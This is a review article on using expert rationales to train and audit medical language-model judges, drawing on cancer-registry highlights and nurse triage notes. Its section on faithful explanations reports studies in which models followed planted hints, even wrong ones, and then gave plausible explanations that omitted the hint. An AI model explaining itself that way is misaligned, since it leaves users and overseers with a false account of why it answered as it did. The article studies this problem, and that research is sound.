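# Expert-written rationales as supervision and audit of language model judgements

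## Expert rationales, critiques and the judges they train

An expert rationale is a specialist's written explanation of why a judgement is right, such as why a pathology report points to a lung tumour or why one reply to a patient is safer than another. Researchers use these rationales to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, either to answer questions or to grade answers. They also compare the rationales with the reasons that models give for their own output. Much of this work comes from medicine, where physicians, nurses and cancer registrars write the rationales.

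In an invented case, a woman asks a chatbot whether her father, who has type 2 diabetes, should start metformin, a common first drug for the disease. His last blood test put his eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter, at 24. The model answers that he should not, because metformin damages the kidneys and his are already weak. A grader who records only a label marks this "correct", since doctors do not start metformin at an eGFR below 30. A physician who has to give reasons writes more: "The advice is right, but the reason is wrong. Metformin does not injure the kidneys. The kidneys clear it from the blood, so at an eGFR below 30 it can build up and, rarely, cause lactic acidosis. The answer should also say that he has other options."

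The label and the physician's note give the same verdict. But training on the label alone will reward the false sentence about kidney damage along with the correct "no". If someone with healthy kidneys then asks whether to stop metformin to protect them, the same error leads to a wrong answer. The physician's note separates the correct advice from the false claim, and it adds a threshold and a mechanism that apply to other patients. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) found that evaluations of medical models mostly report accuracy and similar scores, which reveal little about how a model arrives at its answers.

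### Rationales, critiques and judges

The physician's note is a free-text rationale, written in the expert's own words. An extractive rationale is a set of passages the expert marks in the source document, here perhaps "metformin" and "eGFR at 24". In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for cancer pathology reports and describe both kinds as concise, plausible explanations that justify a document's label.

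Highlighted passages tie an expert's rationale to the evidence, but they cannot supply facts that the text leaves out. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives an example from a task in which annotators decide whether two sentences contradict each other. In one sentence a race dog runs on the track, and in the other it runs around his yard. An annotator can highlight the words that clash, but the free-text explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", is a fact that neither sentence contains. Annotators also usually highlight only enough to support the label, so an unmarked passage may still be good evidence, and a model that points to it is not necessarily wrong.

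The physician's note is also a critique, a written assessment of faults and merits, because it assesses an answer that someone else produced. Language models write critiques too. In this field, a judge is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two, and a critic is a judge that writes a critique with its verdict. A reward model is a judge whose scores developers use to train another model, so the same judge can serve as a reward model or be used only for evaluation. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scalar reward models, which output only a number, from generative reward models, which write a critique of the candidate answers and then name the better one. Generative reward models are attractive where no program can check the answer, as with most medical advice.

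A judge can be trained with outcome supervision, which rewards only the final label or verdict, or with process supervision, which also rewards the reasons given in its critique. Process supervision has a wider meaning in work on mathematics and software agents, where *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) applies the term to scores for intermediate reasoning steps, tool calls or dialogue turns.

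In reference-based judging, the judge scores an answer against an expert's text instead of relying only on its own knowledge. A small test by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, suggests how much this can help. They labelled 49 machine-written critiques as sound or unsound, then had other models classify them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 73 percent when it worked unaided, and on 92 percent when it measured how much each critique overlapped with the core points of a human one. GPT-4o mini improved from 27 percent, which is worse than chance, to 73 percent.

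### Five uses of a rationale

Wiegreffe and Marasović list three uses for human explanations: as additional training material, as models for a system that explains itself, and as a standard for judging explanations. Work with language models has added rewards and prompts. For the metformin note, the five uses look like this:

- Extra training data: developers add the note, or the passages an expert marked, to the training set as further examples with the same label.
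- A text to imitate: the model learns to reproduce the physician's note, word by word, from the question and the answer.
- A source of reward: the model writes its own critique, and a scoring procedure gives it more reward the more of the physician's points it covers.
- An example in a prompt: developers place a few questions with their notes above a new question, and the model's weights stay as they are.
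- An answer key for audits: evaluators compare a finished model's reasons with the physician's, without training anything.

These uses draw on the same scarce notes. A prompt needs a handful of notes, while training may need thousands, and a model's agreement with a note it has learned to imitate is poor evidence in an audit. Marked passages also allow some variants of the first use. Metzner and colleagues describe earlier systems that treat each marked word as a separate label, or that steer the model's internal attention towards the marked words.

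### Why a correct verdict says little about its reasons

A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Suppose a judge has sound grounds in 60 percent of comparisons, always picks the better answer in those, and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is 80 percent, with 60 points from sound grounds and 20 from luck, so a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. If the task had a thousand equally likely answers, lucky guesses would make up fewer than one in a thousand of the same judge's correct verdicts. In general, if a judge has sound grounds in a share s of cases and guesses among n equally likely answers in the rest, the lucky share of its correct verdicts is (1 − s) / (1 − s + ns).

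Wang and colleagues make the same contrast between judging and mathematics, where a correct final number is hard to reach through bad reasoning. Developers who train models on mathematics often delete true-or-false and multiple-choice problems, or rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank questions. A comparison of two answers can't be rewritten this way. Wang and colleagues illustrate the result with two answers on the causes of the French Revolution. The judge picks the better answer and praises its structure, but declares both factually correct. The human critic points out that the other answer contains historical errors.

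A language model judge with a crude habit, such as favouring the longer answer, may be right well over half the time. Its accuracy then looks better than random guessing, even though it has not assessed the quality of the answers. Wang and colleagues found that even leading models gave flawed critiques for 20 to 30 percent of their correct verdicts.

Reinforcement learning can then entrench the flaw. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model produces several outputs for one input, and each output receives a reward. The method then computes an "advantage" for each:

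advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how much the model can change. An older method, PPO, uses an additional model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

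Suppose a judge compares two answers to the metformin question. Answer A advises against the drug because it would build up in the blood, and answer B recommends half the usual dose. The physician prefers A. The table shows four sampled verdicts under two reward schemes. The first rewards only the correct choice, and the second adds half a point if the correct choice comes with a sound reason.

| Sampled verdict and reason | Reward, outcome only | Advantage | Reward with half point for a sound reason | Advantage |
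|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, because B's advice is unsafe at an eGFR of 24 | 1 | +1.00 | 1.5 | +1.35 |
| A, because its tone is warmer | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B, because it names a dose | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |
| B, because half a dose is a fair compromise | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |

Under outcome supervision, the remark about tone gets the same reward as the remark about safety. The advantage applies to every token (a word or part of a word) of the output, so the judge becomes more likely to write about tone the next time. With the extra half point, the sound critique's advantage is more than twice the lucky one's, but the lucky one's is still positive, so training still makes it more likely. If all four verdicts agree with the physician, or all four disagree, the outcome rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues treat the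 case in which all verdicts are wrong as a separate problem.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Process supervision with expert text pushes a judge towards reasons that experts accept, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's decision.

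A model can give a sound explanation that leaves out what led to its answer, without a reader noticing. One medical exam question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, whose white blood cells contain large vacuoles full of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. A model might pick another option at first, then switch to Chediak-Higashi when someone adds a line to the prompt that gives away the correct letter. It might then explain that silver hair, pale skin and the vacuoles are typical of the syndrome. A paediatrician would accept that explanation. But the same findings were in the prompt when the model answered wrongly, and the explanation doesn't mention the added line that changed its answer.

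In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions, with and without hints. The models answered 86 to 92 percent correctly without a hint and 99 or 100 percent with a correct one, so the hint appears to have changed each model's answer from wrong to right on around ten questions. When the hint named a wrong option, the models followed it in 74 to 85 percent of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned a wrong hint about half the time.

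Jacovi and Goldberg argue that expert approval cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, because a person who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also object to human answer keys, because a key records what the model should have done rather than what it did. Their example of an explanation with no guarantee of faithfulness is text from a component trained on human explanations to justify a model's decisions, which is uncomfortably close to the second use in the list above. For clinical reasoning, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends a companion experiment that changes the input or the reasoning and records what happens to the answer.

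In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the case of a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. The model diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited five concepts in support. The answer stayed the same when the researchers deleted the facial malformations from the question, but changed when they deleted the heart defect. The facial malformations may still have contributed to the original diagnosis, since the heart defect could have been enough without them. Bolla and colleagues therefore present their test as a measure of how the output responds to changes, and make no claim about the model's internal mechanism.

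### Origins

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko trained a program to sort film reviews into positive and negative. An annotator highlighted the phrases that justified each label. The researchers then made copies of each review with a highlighted phrase removed, and trained the program to classify the copy with less confidence than the original. At the largest training size, accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.2 percent. Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for most annotators, but the researchers suggested that in some situations this was still a better use of time than labelling more reviews. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) found that training on highlights also improved a system's explanations, as judged by human raters. Meanwhile,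 researchers built collections of free-text explanations for algebra problems, commonsense questions and pairs of sentences. The largest, e-SNLI, covers about 569,000 pairs. Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 65 explanation datasets. Experts had marked passages for a few of them, but the free-text explanations came from crowd workers, students, the researchers themselves or automatic collection.

*Digital Socrates* (Gu, Tafjord and Clark, 2023) deals with critiques of the explanations that models write. It defines a critique as having five parts: the main flaw, its type, a general suggestion, a specific suggestion and a score from 0 to 5. The eight types of flaw include false information, missing information and an answer that does not match its own explanation. GPT-4 drafted critiques of explanations that four models had given for science and commonsense questions. Crowd workers rated some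 of the drafts, and two of the paper's own authors, serving as its "experts", rated and revised a smaller number. The collection holds 26,478 critiques on 4,091 questions. Among critiques that crowd workers had rated as good, 13 percent of those on correct answers reported a flaw in the explanation. The team then trained two small critics. Raters approved 82 percent of the larger one's critiques, against 92 percent of GPT-4's. These critics need no reference explanation, which makes them cheap to run, but they depend on their own knowledge and, as Gu and colleagues warn, can make up facts. That may be tolerable in grade-school science. On the metformin question, a critic with the same misconception about kidneys would let the answer pass, and only a text from someone who knows better would expose the error.

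## Cancer registries: specialists' highlights as extra training data

Cancer registries are among the few sources of expert text in bulk, because their specialists highlight evidence as part of routine quality control. The US National Cancer Institute's SEER programme (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results) collects hundreds of thousands of pathology reports a year, according to *Deep active learning for classifying cancer pathology reports*. Specialists code the reports for details such as the organ where the tumour began, and software now does part of this work. Metzner and colleagues used the specialists' highlights to train better classifiers, and compared the result with adding more coded reports.

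### The audit behind the highlights

The registry software proposes four codes for a report: the primary site, the histology (the type of tumour tissue), the behaviour (such as benign or malignant) and the side of the body. If its confidence in all four is high enough, it codes the report automatically. Specialists review about 10 percent of the reports coded this way. A reviewer who disagrees with the software's top diagnosis enters the correct one and highlights the words that support it, or leaves a comment if the report contains no such words. Metzner and colleagues kept the highlights for the primary site and left out the comments.

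The collection probably includes highlights that don't mark machine errors, although this description implies that they all do. SEER's *Annotation Tasks* (2020), a manual for the reviewers, describes a mode in which they see the software's codes while they work. They must highlight text when they disagree with a code, and may do so in other cases. After a disagreement, a second registrar, typically senior, settles the code and can add or remove highlights.

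The numbers also suggest that reviewers highlighted some reports the software got right, as well as its errors. Metzner and colleagues list 172,120 reports with site highlights and a general pool of about 1.57 million. If reviewers had seen a tenth of that pool and highlighted only errors, the software would have been wrong on practically every report they saw. Hard cases are still over-represented among the highlighted reports. Tumours of unknown origin account for 9.1 percent of them and 0.8 percent of the general pool, although the training set is close to the pool, at 0.9 percent.

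### Highlights compared with more reports

The study covers 128,649 reports from New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah, with 99,125 highlights. A report averages 579 words and a highlight about 14, and a sixth of the training highlights are one or two words long. The researchers trained the models on 87,252 reports and the 96,679 highlights in them. Each highlight became a separate training example, with the highlighted words as the whole text and the cancer site as the label. The models chose among 69 sites and received no highlights at test time.

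Both models build on Clinical Longformer, a small language model pretrained on medical text. The plain model predicts a site directly from Longformer's representation of the report. The phrase-attention model adds a layer that weights some words and phrases more heavily than others.

Highlights might improve a model simply because they add training examples. The researchers therefore trained a control model on the same 87,252 reports plus 96,679 further labelled reports from other tumour cases, with the same mix of cancer sites as the highlights.

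| Model | Measure | Reports only | Plus highlights | Plus more reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Accuracy | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.903 |
| Plain | Macro F1 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.611 |
| Phrase-attention | Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.908 |
| Phrase-attention | Macro F1 | 0.597 | 0.617 | 0.625 |

Accuracy is the share of all test reports that a model classifies correctly, so common cancers dominate it. Breast cancer alone accounts for 26 percent of the test set. Macro F1 gives every site the same weight. For each site, precision is the share of the model's assignments to that site that are right, and recall is the share of the site's reports that the model finds. The two combine into one score:

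F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all 69 sites. If one rare site improves from 0 to 0.28, macro F1 rises by 0.004, which is as much as the plain model gained from the highlights.

Among the 22,012 test reports, highlights gave the plain model about 70 more correct answers, and extra reports gave it about 400. The phrase-attention model gained about 90 from highlights and about 180 from extra reports. In macro F1, the gain from highlights was 9 percent of the gain from extra reports for the plain model and 71 percent for the phrase-attention model, which is a lot for fragments of 14 words. However, switching from the plain model to the phrase-attention model raised macro F1 by 0.030 without new annotation, more than highlights did for either model.

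Extra reports have a clear advantage over highlights for the plain model, but the advantage is uncertain for the phrase-attention model, where the 95 percent confidence intervals for macro F1 overlap (0.610 to 0.623 with highlights, 0.619 to 0.631 with extra reports). The true uncertainty is probably larger, because these intervals are as wide as those for a simple proportion of 22,012 reports, while macro F1 gives cancer sites with fewer than ten test reports the same weight as breast cancer.

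### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Some highlights may be too short or too vague to teach a model anything. Metzner and colleagues tried to remove the weak ones with a measure called sufficiency, which compares the model's confidence on the full report with its confidence on the highlight alone. A companion measure, comprehensiveness, records how much confidence falls when the highlight is missing. Here p is the probability that the model gives to the site it predicted from the full report:

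sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full report) − p(highlight alone))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full report) − p(report without the highlight))

Suppose a model reads a report and gives lung a probability of 0.90. It gives lung 0.75 when it sees only the highlighted words, "adenocarcinoma, right upper lobe", and 0.80 when it sees everything else. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.85, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The highlight is nearly enough to support the prediction, but so is the rest of the report, perhaps because the specimen label also names the lung.

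The registry highlights fit this pattern. Their sufficiency was similar to that of earlier, non-clinical collections, and their comprehensiveness was lower. In a training experiment, models trained on reports with the highlights removed reached 88.1 percent accuracy (plain) and 90.0 percent (phrase-attention), almost the same as with complete reports. Models trained on highlights alone reached 80.1 and 78.0 percent. These classifiers therefore do not need the words that justify a diagnosis to a specialist. Removing the highlights did lower macro F1 by 0.014 and 0.018, which the researchers take as a sign that highlights matter more for rare cancers.

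Filtering by sufficiency gave inconsistent results. About 2,500 highlights scored 0.2 or lower. Without them, macro F1 rose from 0.571 to 0.586 in the plain model and from 0.617 to 0.620 in the phrase-attention model. A stricter threshold of 0.817 removed about 15,700 highlights. The plain model then scored 0.580, still better than without a filter, but the phrase-attention model fell to 0.610.

One problem is that the sufficiency formula rewards agreement with the model's prediction even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the model misclassifies a report as breast cancer with probability 0.70, and the specialist highlights "consistent with lung primary". If the model assigns breast cancer a probability of only 0.10 from those words alone, sufficiency is 0.40, and the stricter filter discards a highlight that could have corrected the model. This can explain only part of the inconsistency,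 because models trained on full reports misclassified only 6 to 7 percent of their own training reports.

The filter also favours common cancers. At the stricter threshold, it kept 95 percent of the highlights for breast cancer but only 70 percent of those for pancreatic cancer. Metzner and colleagues suspect that this is because the model is more confident about sites that appear often in its training data, since they see no reason why specialists would highlight rare cancers less carefully.

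Sufficiency has the same weakness outside medicine. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested four small language models on six collections of text with marked words, for tasks such as detecting hate speech. Some models were more often right on texts where the surrounding words had the most influence, although the researchers had expected models to do best where the marked words were enough for the prediction. They conclude that sufficiency mostly measures the effect of the context and is a poor guide to which rationales will help in training.

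### Small numbers of highlights, and where the model looks

A registry may be able to collect only a few highlights. Metzner and colleagues simulated this by adding 100, 500 or 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancer sites to the full set of reports. The phrase-attention model's macro F1 fell from 0.597 without highlights to between 0.583 and 0.590 with them. The plain model's score started at 0.567 and stayed between 0.555 and 0.570. Results for individual cancers were erratic. The plain model's F1 for kidney cancer was 0.521 without highlights, 0.554 with 500 and 0.432 with 1,000.

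The researchers suggest that a few short fragments act as noise because they look so unlike full reports. Chance differences between training runs could produce similar swings. All 87,252 reports stayed in the training set, so the experiment doesn't show what highlights would do for a registry with few reports. It also had no control with 100 or 1,000 extra reports, so the main comparison wasn't made at this scale.

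*ER-Test* (2022) contains a similar irregularity. The researchers trained a model on short film reviews and used human highlights to steer which words it relied on. On a different set of film reviews, the model's accuracy was 89.8 percent without highlights. Accuracy was 92.4 percent when a random 5 percent of the training reviews had highlights, 86.2 percent at 15 percent, 89.8 percent at 50 percent and 95.5 percent at 100 percent.

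Highlights might still make a model's behaviour easier for experts to accept. To test this, Metzner and colleagues identified the words that the phrase-attention model weighted most heavily in 2,446 highlighted test reports, and measured how much these words overlapped with the specialist's highlights. They call this overlap rationale coverage. It was highest after training on reports plus highlights and lowest after training on highlights alone. Training on extra reports gave similar coverage for single words but lower coverage for phrases.

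This is a modest gain in plausibility. It does not establish faithfulness because, as the researchers acknowledge, it is disputed whether attention weights show what produced a prediction. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) found a similarly small effect for hospital diagnosis codes in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*. They trained a model to attend to passages that Google's Gemini 2 Flash had selected. Overlap with passages marked by medical professionals rose by about one percentage point, while macro F1 barely changed, at 67.9 percent against 68.2.

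### How far the conclusion reaches

Metzner and colleagues recommend that registries seeking accuracy label more reports instead of highlighting old ones. This is sensible advice for registries, because specialists code reports anyway and the general pool is more than ten times the size of the training set. The researchers make an exception for cases where no more reports are available, when highlighting all the existing ones can still help.

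The comparison may still overstate the advantage of new reports. Because the base training set consists of reports that specialists had highlighted, 83 percent of it comes from New Jersey and 2 percent from Utah. The test set is closer to the general pool, with 49 percent from New Jersey and 15 percent from Utah. The highlights come from the base reports, so they share the same imbalance. The researchers drew the control reports at random and matched them by cancer site. If those reports also came from the general pool, they added more text from Louisiana and Utah, and part of their benefit would come from resembling the test set. A fairer control would also match the registries and include the same proportion of reports that the software had miscoded.

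The recommendation could also change depending on how long a highlight and a new label take, which Metzner and colleagues did not measure. If gains grow in proportion to the number of annotations, a highlight is worth collecting for the plain model only if it takes less than about a tenth of the time needed for a new label. For the phrase-attention model, it can take up to about 70 percent of that time. A reviewer who has just corrected a code has already found the evidence, and 90 percent of the training reports have only one highlight, so adding it may take a few seconds. Someone who returns to an old report has to read it again. Metzner and colleagues therefore agree with Zaidan and colleagues that collecting the label and the highlight together is most efficient.

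*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) gives prices for annotating images. A label costs 1.2 cents and a marked region about 3.6 cents, and training with both needed at most a third as many images for the same performance. The paper concludes that marking regions is the better investment. But the two annotations together cost about 4.8 cents per image, four times as much as a label alone, so using a third as many images would not save money. The reduction must be more than fourfold, and it sometimes reached tenfold when the training set was very small.

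Highlights may also have benefits that the registry study could not detect, because all its test reports came from the same three registries as the training reports. In *ER-Test*, highlights barely changed accuracy on reviews from the same collection as the training data (94.2 percent without them, 94.1 percent with them). They improved accuracy on other collections, including Yelp reviews, where it rose from 92.1 to 94.6 percent. Reports from a fourth registry, with its own templates and abbreviations, would be a better test of whether highlights teach a model what to look for.

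How a model uses the highlights also matters. In preliminary runs, Metzner and colleagues trained a plain model to predict which words a specialist had highlighted, and its macro F1 fell from 0.547 to 0.525. Another version, which used the highlights to direct part of its attention, scored 0.573, better than the plain model with highlights as extra examples (0.562) but worse than the phrase-attention model without any highlights (0.582). In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found that forcing a model to match human highlights as closely as possible does not necessarily maximize its accuracy. Training methods that allowed for this improved accuracy by up to 3 percent.

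The registry models are small classifiers that output a label and cannot write a reason. Larger language models can learn to produce rationales, but this does not necessarily make them more accurate. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict dementia within five years from health records. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a person who develops the disease above one who does not, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over many training settings, models trained on labels alone scored 0.734, and models trained to write a rationale before the label scored about 0.60. Another model wrote the training rationales, and a clinical expert had judged them medically accurate.

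The order of the rationale and label affected the results. In a separate comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.771 when trained on labels alone, 0.676 with the rationale before the label and 0.788 with the same rationale after it. Su and colleagues' explanation is that the model that wrote the rationales had the correct answer, whereas the trained model has to write its own rationale before it answers, and a poor one can lead it to a wrong answer. Similar rationales raised the average score from 0.563 to 0.648 when used as examples in a prompt.

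Training on rationales can lower a model's scores even when the label comes first. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained models on Chinese language tasks with machine-written rationales. Their smallest model averaged 73.4 percent with labels alone, 61.3 percent with the rationale first and 68.1 percent with the label first. A long rationale has far more words than a label, so it dominates the training signal. When the researchers calculated the error on labels and rationales separately and gave both equal weight, the average rose to 77.0 percent.

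Both studies support the view that labels are hard to improve on, and both found a way to make rationales useful. But their rationales came from machines rather than from experts such as nurses or registrars. Neither study made Metzner and colleagues' comparison between adding rationales and adding the same number of labelled cases.

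## Telephone triage: reasons written by nurses, by machines, or by both

When someone calls a health advice line, a nurse decides whether the caller should go to an emergency department, see a doctor within days or stay at home. On Health Link 811, the provincial line in Alberta, Canada, nurses write a note on the call and record the recommended level of care, called a disposition, with a rationale for it. In *Reason2Decide*, Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) used these records to train small models to choose a disposition and explain it. They also had a language model write rationales for the same calls, so the study can compare nurse-written and machine-written rationales on the same task.

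The training set has about 171,000 notes, and the test set has another 9,700. The 12 dispositions range from home care to an immediate ambulance call. The most common has 33,633 training notes and the rarest has 239. Because the classes are so uneven, the researchers rely mainly on macro F1. They use three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, with 77 million to 800 million parameters.

### Explaining a label that may be wrong

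A model that explains its decisions is usually trained on notes paired with the correct disposition, and learns to write the matching rationale. In use, it has only its own predicted disposition, which may be wrong, and it has not been trained on wrong ones. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, a term from text generation, where a model trained to continue correct sentences must later continue its own. One remedy, scheduled sampling, gradually replaces the correct words with the model's own words during training. Hasan and colleagues apply this method to the disposition, gradually replacing the correct one with the model's prediction.

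One of their examples concerns an infant with repeated episodes of gasping for air. The correct disposition is "Go to ED Now", meaning the emergency department, and the reference rationale explains that the gasping may be a sign of serious breathing difficulty. Suppose this note were in the training set. In stage 1, the model reads the note and learns to write the rationale, without seeing any disposition:

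stage 1 loss = −log P(reference rationale | note)

P is the probability the model gives the whole reference text. Training lowers the loss by raising that probability. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11.

In stage 2, the same model learns to predict and explain together:

prediction loss = −log P(correct disposition | note)

explanation loss = −log P(reference rationale | note, stated disposition)

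total loss = α × prediction loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

The weight α rises from 0 to 0.7 over the first 5 percent of training steps and then stays there. The model therefore begins by training on explanations alone, and predictions later get more than twice the weight of explanations.

Scheduled sampling sets the stated disposition to the model's own current prediction with probability π, and to the correct disposition otherwise. The probability is 0 for the first 5 percent of the steps, then rises steadily, passing 0.5 after 35 percent and reaching its ceiling of 0.9 after 59 percent. Hasan and colleagues keep some correct labels to the end so that the model's errors don't build on each other.

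Suppose the model predicts that the infant should see a doctor within 24 hours. Early in stage 2, it gets the note with "Go to ED Now" and learns to write the rationale about serious breathing difficulty. Late in stage 2, it usually gets the note with its own, milder disposition, but the target text stays the same, so it is still trained to write that the infant needs immediate evaluation. It therefore learns to describe the danger in the note even when the stated disposition is too mild, rather than to justify its wrong prediction.

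This could be useful on an advice line, because a nurse who sees a warning about breathing next to "within 24 hours" has a reason to check. However, Hasan and colleagues describe the method as teaching the model to explain its own predictions, but when a prediction is wrong, the loss trains the model to write a rationale that does not explain it. At test time the model predicts before it explains, so the rationale cannot have contributed to the prediction. Su and colleagues used the same order, which worked better for their dementia models.

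On the infant's note, Reason2Decide chose the emergency department and reproduced the reference rationale word for word. The researchers compared it with two versions of an older method, Distilling Step-by-Step, which trains one model to predict and explain as separate tasks. One version wrote that gasping with fever required immediate evaluation but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 hours. The other chose the emergency department, but its rationale described normal breathing and no fever.

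There is little evidence that scheduled sampling improves explanations. Without it, the macro F1 of the 250-million-parameter model fell from 59.92 to 57.28, but the similarity of its rationales to the reference texts hardly changed. Hasan and colleagues did not report how well rationales matched predictions without scheduled sampling, although exposure bias should show up first in that match. Omitting stage 1 lowered macro F1 to 58.25.

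### Three versions of the same reasons

The nurses' rationales look like items they selected from a triage protocol during the call, rather than free accounts of their thinking. One of the two published samples reads "[1] MILD-MODERATE pain AND [2] constant AND [3] present > 2 hours", and the other has the same numbered form and refers to "guideline advice". The 12 dispositions also include "See More Appropriate Guideline".

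For the second version, Qwen-3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, rewrote the nurse's text as a grammatical sentence without adding information. For the third, a model generated an explanation of the nurse's disposition from the note and the disposition itself. The paper does not name this model separately, but the description implies it was also Qwen-3 8B. Its explanation for the call about constant pain was that abdominal pain, bowel changes and recent confusion needed urgent evaluation.

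The protocol item records a criterion that the nurse applied, with a two-hour threshold that can separate one disposition from the next. The machine's text mentions the confusion and the bowel changes, which the item leaves out, but the machine wrote it after the decision and without access to the nurse's reasons. Both published machine samples end with "ensure appropriate treatment", a phrase that would fit almost any disposition.

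Hasan and colleagues compared the three versions using the smallest T5 model and 12 percent of the data. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a generated rationale shares with its reference, and BERTScore measures similarity of meaning. Qwen-3 8B scored overlap, or how much of the reference appeared in the generated rationale, from 1 to 5. One version of Distilling Step-by-Step uses the training checkpoint with the best F1, and the other uses the one with the lowest loss. F1 values are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

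| Rationales | Training method | Macro F1 | BERTScore | BLEU | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Labels only | 48.78 ± 0.44 | – | – | – |
| Machine-written | Step-by-Step (F1) | 49.69 ± 0.58 | 90.68 | 15.00 | 2.43 |
| Machine-written | Step-by-Step (loss) | 47.27 ± 0.40 | 90.38 | 13.72 | 2.37 |
| Machine-written | Reason2Decide | 50.06 ± 0.14 | 91.02 | 16.46 | 2.50 |
| Nurse-written | Step-by-Step (F1) | 48.01 ± 0.39 | 87.67 | 24.88 | 2.51 |
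| Nurse-written | Step-by-Step (loss) | 46.76 ± 1.02 | 87.51 | 23.87 | 2.47 |
| Nurse-written | Reason2Decide | 50.76 ± 1.01 | 88.06 | 26.62 | 2.62 |
| Nurse-written, tidied | Step-by-Step (F1) | 47.48 ± 2.11 | 90.15 | 22.47 | 2.54 |
| Nurse-written, tidied | Step-by-Step (loss) | 45.05 ± 3.07 | 89.89 | 20.68 | 2.48 |
| Nurse-written, tidied | Reason2Decide | 51.14 ± 0.44 | 90.46 | 24.03 | 2.64 |

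Reason2Decide has the best F1 with every kind of rationale, and its three scores are within 1.1 points of each other. The researchers conclude that machine-written rationales can replace costly human ones. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because stage 1 used machine-written rationales in all three conditions. Even the "nurse-written" model was trained on nurses' text only in stage 2.

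Distilling Step-by-Step has no separate first stage, so it compares the two sources of rationales more cleanly. In the version selected by F1, machine rationales scored 0.9 points above labels alone, and nurses' rationales scored 0.8 below. With Reason2Decide, however, both versions of the nurses' text scored higher than the machine's. With three runs per condition and differences this small, neither source is clearly better.

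The text scores are even weaker evidence about authorship, because each model is compared with a different reference. Protocol items repeat the same phrases from call to call, which makes them easier to match word for word and probably explains the high BLEU scores. On the grader's overlap scale, 2 means "almost no overlap" and 3 means "some but not most", so even the best model reproduced little of its reference on average.

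On the full data, where all rationales were machine-written, Reason2Decide raised macro F1 over training on labels alone from 52.69 to 55.88 in the small model, from 57.10 to 59.92 in the medium one and from 56.85 to 60.58 in the large one. The large model's label-only runs varied widely (standard deviation 7.21), and the better version of Distilling Step-by-Step reached 59.43. The results also allow a rough comparison between adding data and training with rationales, like the one Metzner and colleagues made for cancer registries. With labels alone, using all the data instead of 12 percent raised the small model's F1 by 3.9 points. On the 12 percent, Reason2Decide added 1.3 to 2.4 points without any new notes.

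Qwen-3 8B also graded the rationales on the full data. The large Reason2Decide model scored 4.43 out of 5 for "correctness", against 4.19 for the best alternative. This score measures whether the rationale fits the disposition the model predicted, so a coherent argument for a wrong disposition can get full marks. Qwen-3 8B had apparently written the reference rationales, and it may favour text that resembles its own. Hasan and colleagues did not have people rate the rationales, and they acknowledge this limitation.

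### Machines draft, physicians correct

Developers can also have a machine write the rationale and an expert correct it. In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) did this for a Chinese medical model. They started with 362,130 multiple-choice questions, each with an answer and a machine-written chain of reasoning. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed them, and 311,088 remained.

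Physicians first checked whether the question and answer were correct and clinically acceptable. Licensed experts then scored the reasoning on five criteria and rewrote any that got less than full marks. Meanwhile, another model, DeepSeek-R1, tried to answer each question up to five times. It failed every time on 6.4 percent of the questions, which went to an expert panel. At least two licensed clinicians approved every item that remained. The team stored the scores and edits with each item so a hospital can later trace who checked what.

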